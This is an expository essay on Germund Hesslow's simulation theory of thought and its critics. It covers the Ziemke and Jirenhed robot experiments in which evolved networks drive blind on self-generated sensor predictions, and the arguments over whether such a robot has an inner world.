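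Hesslow wrote in 2002 that anticipation had weaker specific support than simulated action and simulated perception, and in 2012 he still found little direct evidence for it. Nerve fibres running from the frontal lobes to all parts of the sensory cortex could provide the mechanism, but their function is poorly understood. People judge better how far they can tilt a glass before the water spills if they imagine tilting it themselves. When people recall a scene while looking at a blank screen, their eyes move as if they were looking around it. Hesslow takes this as a sign that behaviour drives the imagery, but the imagery might equally well be causing the eye movements.

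The brain responds less to sensations that a person causes, which is why it is hard to tickle oneself. This well-known finding seems to count against Hesslow's theory. He answers that the damping comes after the movement, whereas anticipation comes before it. He may well be right about the timing, but his theory needs the brain to treat a prediction as a sensation, which is rather different from using the prediction to weaken a sensation.

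### Inner agents and internal models

Hesslow rejects the idea that someone or something in the brain must run the simulation and judge the results. The same stimuli that set off real behaviour can set off a simulation, and during ordinary activity people's thoughts are always a few steps ahead of events. A simulated perception evokes whatever emotion the real one has come to evoke, and that emotion encourages or discourages the action.

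Graziano and Morsella (2020), in *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness*, take a similar view. They argue that simulation alone is not enough to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so a general who didn't know what a favourable result looks like would gain nothing from simulating battles. In their account, unconscious systems supply the judgement by reacting to an imagined event as if it were real. This works well for a dark box that has become associated with shocks, but less obviously for chess, another of Hesslow's examples, because most positions have no settled feeling attached to them. The player would have to continue the simulation until it reached a position that did.

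Hesslow's suspicion of inner agents also explains his vocabulary. In the lecture he listed "representations", "internal models of the world" and "information storage" among the terms of a psychology he dismissed as "homunculus theories in a new guise". A homunculus is a little man inside the head who looks at the pictures and reads the maps, and whose own abilities then need explaining. The list conflicts slightly with his physiology, since he and his colleagues soon argued that a single Purkinje cell stores an interval. But the cell doesn't need a homunculus to read the interval, which is presumably what matters to him.

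Can a theory built on prediction really do without models? Rick Grush, a philosopher in San Diego, thinks that thought depends on them. In his "emulation" theory, the brain contains circuits that imitate the body and its surroundings. They receive a copy of each motor command and predict what the senses will report. During normal movement the brain corrects the prediction when the report arrives:

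estimate = prediction + K × correction

The correction is the change that would make the estimate agree fully with the senses. K, which engineers call the Kalman gain, determines how much of it the brain applies. K is high when the senses are reliable and low when they are noisy. To imagine a movement, the brain blocks the command to the muscles and sets K to zero, so the prediction continues without correction from the senses. Hesslow has no comparable account of how people keep what they see out of a daydream when their eyes are open.

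Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, calls the rival "simulation theory" of imagined movement half correct. He compares it to a pilot who moves her hands and feet with neither an aircraft nor a flight simulator attached. Nothing would appear on the instruments. Similarly, a plan to move an arm differs from the feeling of an arm moving, and something has to turn the plan into the feeling.

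This is a good objection to the view, which Grush attributes to the neurophysiologist Marc Jeannerod, that motor activity alone produces imagery. It doesn't apply to Hesslow, because in his theory anticipation turns plans into perceptions. Grush's evidence from phantom limbs doesn't count against Hesslow either. Amputees whose limb was paralysed before they lost it often cannot move the phantom, while other amputees often can. Grush suggests that during the paralysis the emulator learned that commands to the limb have no effect. But learned associations between commands and sensations would have changed in the same way.

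In fact the two theories are so close that Hesslow's looks like a version of Grush's. Anticipation takes the present perception and a prepared action and delivers the next perception:

(s1, r1) → s2

Grush defines an emulator by the same kind of input and output, and says one could be just a large table of remembered associations. By that definition, Hesslow's learned predictions are a model. Responding to the robot researchers Owen Holland and Rod Goodman, Hesslow accepts that if an internal model is only a pattern of connections that gives the right outputs, then his associations explain how the brain acquires one. But he avoids the term because he thinks it seems to explain more than it does, like the "dormitive virtue" once supposed to explain why opium makes people sleepy.

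Part of this disagreement is about words, but two questions of fact remain. Grush holds that specialised circuits make the predictions, while Hesslow holds that the systems that normally move the body and perceive the world make them. Grush also expects the brain's model to have working parts that correspond to things like the angle of the elbow and the inertia of the arm. Such a model could predict what will happen in a combination of circumstances the person has never encountered, whereas a table could only return the closest case it had stored. Hesslow needs something like this for his imaginary flight, because saying that the brain reuses familiar pieces does not explain how it fits them together.

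### Why an inner world should follow

Hesslow believes that the theory also solves one of the problems of consciousness, the appearance of an inner world. He uses "inner world" to mean experience that does not depend directly on present input from the senses. If covert actions can produce sensory activity like that of real perception, a person can do something very like acting and seeing the results without dealing with the outside world. He argues that the appearance of an inner world is therefore an unavoidable consequence of simulation.

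He uses the same reasoning against the idea that imagined things must be made of a special mental material. People appear in a mirror, but nobody thinks it contains people. It only sends the eye a pattern of light like the one real people would send. Likewise, when no tree is there, the brain can still produce the activity that a tree would cause. In the lecture he said that an internally generated stimulus can prompt the same range of behaviour as an external one, such as describing the tree, pointing to it or drawing it. He does not mean that the brain paints a picture of the tree for someone to look at.

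This is a convincing explanation of how experience can lack an outside object. But it assumes that the sensory activity in ordinary seeing comes with an experience, and the philosopher David Chalmers wanted to know why it does. Hesslow quotes his question: "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" Hesslow takes this partly as asking for the mechanism behind the inner world, which simulation might provide, but he acknowledges that Chalmers means more than this. The theory does not address the further question of why any of the activity feels like something.

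Even if one accepts the argument's premises, "unavoidable" is too strong, because activity in the sensory cortex can occur without any experience that a person can report. Markkula discusses an experiment in which people had to identify one item and then look for a word shown shortly afterwards. They often missed the word, but early activity in their visual areas appeared whether or not they saw it. Activity further forward in the brain appeared only when they saw the word. If real stimuli can activate the visual cortex without being consciously seen, simulated ones presumably can too.

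People with aphantasia, who report no visual imagery, raise a related difficulty because they can still plan and remember. A defender of Hesslow could say that they simulate with imagined sounds or movements instead, which would fit the theory. Or perhaps they simulate sights without experiencing them, but in that case simulation does not guarantee an inner world.

Markkula asks why people say they have experiences, rather than why they have them. He answers that people claim to be conscious of something when they try to describe it covertly, in enough sensory detail, and find that they can. Hesslow's lecture slides contain a similar idea. Someone who sees a ball prepares to kick it, catch it and name it, and each preparation evokes a simulated perception, which the person can report if asked about the ball. On one slide Hesslow asks when the subject became conscious, and answers that there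 was no such moment. This explains the report without any special moment of awareness, but only readers who already think there is nothing more to explain will accept it as an answer to Chalmers.

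## The robot experiments with Tom Ziemke and the claim of an inner world

If thought needs only perception, action and learned predictions, a very simple machine should be capable of a little thought. Hesslow explored this idea with Tom Ziemke, who worked in computer science at the University of Skövde, and Dan-Anders Jirenhed, who wrote a master's dissertation on the subject at Linköping University in 2001. Jirenhed worked in Ziemke's department that autumn and ran the more successful of their two sets of experiments there. By 2005 Ziemke was a professor of cognitive science, and Jirenhed had joined Hesslow at Lund as a doctoral student working on conditioning.

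The theory seemed to fill a gap in the robotics of the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had written that "the world is its own best model", and many researchers were building robots that reacted directly to their sensors and stored no description of their surroundings. These robots often did well, but a robot that only reacts has nothing to guide it when its sensors fail. People cope much better. In experiments that Lee and Thompson published in 1982, people looked round a room and then, without being able to see, walked to marks on the floor, avoided obstacles and threw things at targets almost as well as when they could look. Hesslow's theory suggested how a robot might do something similar without a map.

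### Ten steps without sensors

In *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots* (2001), Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke simulated on a computer the Khepera, a round two-wheeled research robot about 55 millimetres across. Its eight infrared sensors detect walls only within about 55 millimetres. A small neural network turned the eight readings into a speed for each wheel. It had three hidden units between input and output, and at each step it also received their previous activity, which gave it a short memory.

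The researchers evolved the strengths of the network's connections rather than programming them. They scored 150 networks on how fast and straight they drove without hitting anything, let the best 30 reproduce with random mutations, and repeated this for 500 generations. Networks that could steer safely appeared within 100 generations. In a second experiment, the networks also had to predict what all eight sensors would read at the next step. The researchers picked the 60 best drivers of each generation and then the 30 best predictors among them.

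To test whether these predictions could replace the sensors, they took the 20 best predictors from each of two simple mazes and let each one drive normally for 200 or 250 steps. They then disconnected the sensors for ten steps and fed the network its own predictions while the wheels kept turning. They reconnected the sensors for 40 steps before disconnecting them again, and repeated this until each robot had driven blind five times.

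This mostly failed. Two typical robots had only one collision between them, but ten steps is too few to hit much. Both came close to the walls and usually failed to start a turn when they should have.

One of these robots normally drove by keeping a wall on its right. Its network predicted that the rightmost sensor would always read the maximum, which was correct most of the time, but completely missed the changes on the left that helped to control its turns. The sensors' short range made this kind of error likely. The front sensors detect a wall only when the robot has almost reached it, so they detect nothing for most of a run. A network that predicts no change therefore scores well for accuracy, although it is wrong exactly when the robot has to turn.

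Jirenhed and colleagues concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against Hesslow's theory. They also thought the comparison with people was unfair, since Lee and Thompson's subjects had seen the whole room before they had to do without sight. In his 2012 review, Hesslow cites both this study and its successor as demonstrations that anticipation can enable robots to navigate a simple environment, but only the successor showed this.

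### Blind laps

For the second study, Ziemke and colleagues gave the simulated robot a sensor with a range of about 30 centimetres and a much easier world, a circuit of four equally long corridors. The sensor looked over the tops of the walls and detected only four rods, one beyond the end of each corridor. As the robot approached a rod, the readings changed gradually over many steps, so they should be easier to predict than a wall that suddenly appears.

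They also split the network into two modules. A steering module turned ten sensor readings into two wheel speeds. A prediction module used the readings and the wheel speeds to predict the next ten readings. Neither module had memory, and the networks with memory that the team also tried did less well.

The steering module evolved first, in a population of 200 over at least 10,000 generations. At each step, a robot earned

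f = v₁ + v₂ − |v₁ − v₂|,

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the two wheels, from 0 for full reverse through 0.5 for standing still to 1 for full speed ahead. The formula works out as twice the speed of the slower wheel. Driving straight ahead at full speed earns 2 points a step, while spinning on the spot, with one wheel at 1 and the other at 0, earns nothing. A robot that crashed early lost the chance to earn more.

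The researchers evolved the prediction module second and scored it by the same formula while the robot drove blind. The most important change from 2001 was that a module's score now depended on how well its readings made the existing steering module drive, whether or not those readings were accurate.

This time some robots could drive without their sensors. In the example Ziemke and colleagues analyse most closely, the robot drove one lap with its sensor and a second without it, and the two paths are hard to tell apart. The blind lap took more than 100 steps and included four well-timed turns. Some robots kept going for hundreds of steps, but many others eventually crashed, often after a fairly small mistake. One turned too early at the first corner, but when the researchers removed the walls and let it continue, it traced the shape of the circuit quite accurately at a slightly wrong angle.

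The method worked only with some styles of driving. Some steering modules drove the robot straight at a rod and then turned it sharply, and the team never found a prediction module that let such a robot drive blind. Evolving the two modules together also failed, which surprised the researchers, who had expected this to favour behaviour that was easy to predict.

### Was the robot imagining rods?

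With every prediction module the team found, the readings that the robot generated for itself looked little like the real ones. The steering module's hidden units also behaved differently on the two laps. With the sensor on, one hidden unit kept the robot moving forward as long as a rod was in view. When the robot had turned far enough to lose the rod, this unit became less active and the robot turned right for five steps. On the blind lap, the same unit stayed fully active throughout, and two others produced the turn, which took four steps.

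Part of the reason is that an accurate prediction module would not have worked. For several steps in the middle of a turn, no rod is in view and the real readings stay the same. Since neither module has a memory, identical readings always lead to the same wheel speeds and the same prediction. A module that correctly predicted "still no rod" would get this back as its next input, predict it again, and leave the robot turning in circles. The successful modules avoided this by generating readings that changed a little at each step, which in effect served as a count of the steps until it was time to stop turning.

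It is therefore hard to call them simulated perceptions. Hesslow's theory requires sensory activity that resembles the activity in real perception, and the activity at the robot's input lacks this resemblance. Ziemke and colleagues raise the problem themselves. They suggest that the robot's equivalent of a perception might be found in the hidden units, two of which behaved roughly alike on both laps, but they ask, "does it make sense to consider them perceptions?" and leave the question open.

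The shape of the blind path also does not settle whether the robot had an inner world. The circuit had four equal corridors with a right turn after each, so repeating a fixed routine of so many steps forward and so many steps turning would have produced the same path. Corridors of different lengths would have been a harder test, because the robot would have needed to keep track of which corridor it was in.

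The experiment still shows that a network with no map can drive a robot for a long time on input it generates itself, as long as that input preserves whatever the steering depends on. This is a result about control, and it gives much less support to the idea that the robot had anything like a picture of a rod in front of it.

### From blind driving to an inner world

Hesslow and Jirenhed made the philosophical claim without Ziemke. Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007), in *The inner world of a simple robot*, published their argument in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on machine consciousness. It has four steps:

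1. An inner world can be taken to be a critical feature of consciousness.
2. In people, the appearance of an inner world comes from the brain's ability to simulate behaviour and perception.
3. Perception can be simulated in the robot.
4. There is therefore a prima facie case that the robot has an inner world in the same sense as people do.

They accept that the robot is extremely simple. After discussing objections, they conclude that it could easily be improved, without any new principle, until it became "intuitively reasonable" to say it had an inner world.

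Hesslow and Jirenhed presented a second paper, "Must Robots be Zombies?", at a symposium on AI and consciousness in Arlington, Virginia, that November. It appeared in the proceedings as "Must Machines Be Zombies?". In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves just like a conscious person but has no experience. In this paper they went further and argued that the robot, or an extended version that works on the same principles, has subjective experience in the same sense as humans do.

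According to the theory, people can simulate both behaviour and perception, but the robot's actions were not covert, because its wheels turned throughout the blind laps. Disconnecting the motors would be an easy fix. Nothing from outside reaches the network during a blind lap, so the sequence of predictions and motor commands would stay exactly the same. The robot would then stand still while going through the whole lap internally, which is what Hesslow means by simulation.

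The claim that the robot simulates perception is harder to defend, for the reasons already given. Even if a better robot generated readings just like the real ones, Hesslow and Jirenhed's conclusion would not follow from their premises. Hesslow's account of the inner world in people assumes that ordinary seeing is an experience. For the robot, the same reasoning shows only that *if* detecting a rod is an experience, simulating that detection may be one too. The comparison with people was supposed to establish whether there is anything it is like for a ten-input network to detect a rod, but it leaves that question open.

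They could reply that nothing more is going on in people either, and that anyone who asks for an extra ingredient should say what it is. That reply would fit Hesslow's dislike of special mental materials. It would also make the robot an illustration of his theory of consciousness rather than independent evidence for it, because only someone who already accepts that simulation is enough has reason to accept the conclusion about the robot.

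### Describing and drawing the obstacle

In his 2012 lecture at Lund, Hesslow asked himself why what happens in the robot is "not merely a causal chain" and why not all internal events count as inner worlds. These are good objections, because many systems take their own output as input. A microphone held too close to its loudspeaker does so, and nobody thinks the howl is an inner world.

Hesslow responded by imagining a more capable robot. It could respond differently to different inputs and in many ways to the same input, for instance by describing an obstacle in words or drawing it, and it could do all this when the input was simulated. His idea seems to be that an internal event counts as a simulated perception if it can replace a real one across a wide range of behaviour. That would rule out the microphone. It would also give some content to the claim that the robot imagines an *obstacle*,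 since one could ask it to draw what it was imagining and compare the drawing with the real obstacle.

The actual robot would probably fail this test. Its self-generated readings can replace real ones for steering, but they look so different that a drawing module trained on real rods would be unlikely to interpret them correctly. Ten readings control only two wheel speeds, so many different patterns produce the same movement, and evolution did not select for realistic ones.

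Hesslow's extension might fix this. If the same simulated readings had to support steering, describing and drawing at once, far fewer patterns would work, and those that did would have to carry much of the information in the real readings. The robot would also need memory, or it would get stuck in the middle of a turn. Hesslow could fairly say that memory is not a new principle, since the 2001 networks had it. But the networks with memory were less successful at driving blind, so the claim that the robot could "easily" be improved was a prediction that nobody had yet tested.

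Even a robot that could describe and draw what it was simulating would leave the original dispute largely unresolved. It would seem more natural to speak of the robot's inner world, but partly because the people watching are used to meeting such abilities only in other people.

Towards the end of the lecture, Hesslow asked whether animals and robots can have inner worlds, and answered, "Yes, if their 'brains' can generate their own input." Taken literally, this condition would again include the microphone, so he presumably also meant to require flexible responses. He does not seem to have commented publicly on current AI systems, and work on machine consciousness from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to have taken up his robot.

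### What other researchers thought was missing

Ziemke became more doubtful about the comparison between robots and living things. His chapter "What's Life Got To Do With It?" came out in 2007, the same year as the two papers on the robot's inner world. According to the review by Aleksander, Awret and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, Ziemke held that organisms and robots may both be called autonomous agents, but that their autonomy and agency are "fundamentally different". An organism continually builds and maintains itself, whereas a robot's parts are made by other processes, in factories and laboratories. Ziemke drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's idea that a self begins with the brain's continuous monitoring of the state of the body, and warned against assuming that things that behave alike must work alike inside.

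Ziemke was writing about robots in general, but his warning applies directly to the claim that a robot's inner world would become "intuitively reasonable" once the robot could talk and draw. The corridor robot had no body to look after and could lose only points, so on this view it had no self to have an inner world. The warning doesn't affect the narrower claim that a robot can run on simulated input, which Ziemke had helped to show.

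The reviewer of the chapter objected that if consciousness needs the autonomy of a self-maintaining system, and an artefact can never become one, then people will never build a conscious machine unless it is biological. That would be unwelcome to anyone working on machine consciousness, but it doesn't show that Ziemke was wrong. The weaker point in Ziemke's view is the link between self-maintenance and experience. Plants maintain themselves too, so experience must need something else, and Hesslow could suggest that this is simulation.

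Susan Stuart, another contributor to that review, makes a similar argument in *Conscious machines*, citing Ziemke. She argues that a machine could have experience only if it had muscles rich in feeling and a nervous system that could build a memory of touch and movement through repeated action. Such a machine would also have an "anticipatory" imagination based on movement. Stuart therefore agrees with Hesslow that imagination grows out of action, but she would not accept turning two simulated wheels as the kind of action that matters.

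Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, used Hesslow's theory to design a control system for a simulated robot. His *A Cognitive Architecture that Combines Internal Simulation with a Global Workspace* describes how the robot anticipates and plans by internally simulating its interaction with the environment, with something like emotion guiding its choices. The robot could try out an action internally and become less inclined to perform it if it led to something unpleasant, much as Hesslow thinks Tolman's rats did at the junction of the maze. Shanahan found that he also needed global workspace theory to capture the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its specialised systems. Shanahan was cautious about crediting the robot with real experience.

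The argument about the corridor robot has a weakness. If some simulations go unnoticed, as seems likely in people, a theory of the inner world has to explain what makes the others conscious. Hesslow's requirement that one simulated input allow many possible responses partly explains this, and resembles the idea of broadcasting. But he proposed it as an extension of the robot, and the robot he and Jirenhed wrote about used its simulated input in only one way.

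"First, Scale Up to the Robotic Turing Test, Then Worry about Feeling", by Stevan Harnad and Peter Scherzer, posed a more sweeping challenge in the same Arlington proceedings. To pass the robotic Turing test, a robot must be able to do everything a person can do. Hesslow and Jirenhed worked in the opposite order and asked about experience in one of the simplest robots available. Researchers can trace everything in a simple robot, down to the single hidden unit that starts a turn. But hardly anyone has firm intuitions about whether such a robot has experiences, so it is a poor case for testing a theory of them.

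### Later models

Two lines of work addressed problems that the corridor robot had left unsolved. Ziemke and colleagues had noted that predicting one time step ahead helps control movement, but that anticipation and planning should also be possible at a more abstract level. In a follow-up the same year, Ziemke, John Stening and Henrik Jacobsson used a Khepera robot that grouped its experience into a few recurring situations, roughly "corridor" or "corner", and learned to predict which would come next. It could run through a sequence of these situations without moving. This is closer than the blind laps to what Hesslow had in mind when he wrote about imagining Paris without imagining the journey.

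At Lund, Hesslow worked with Magnus Johnsson and others on the associative self-organizing map. An ordinary self-organizing map is a sheet of artificial neurons that learns to respond to similar inputs in neighbouring places. The associative version also learns connections from other maps, or from its own earlier activity, which can then evoke the pattern a real input would have produced. It is trained to make the evoked pattern resemble the real one, whereas the 2005 experiment did not train for this resemblance. Hesslow cites the resulting models, from 2010 and 2011, for the idea that a chain of learned predictions can serve as a cognitive map, but he did not claim that the models had an inner world.
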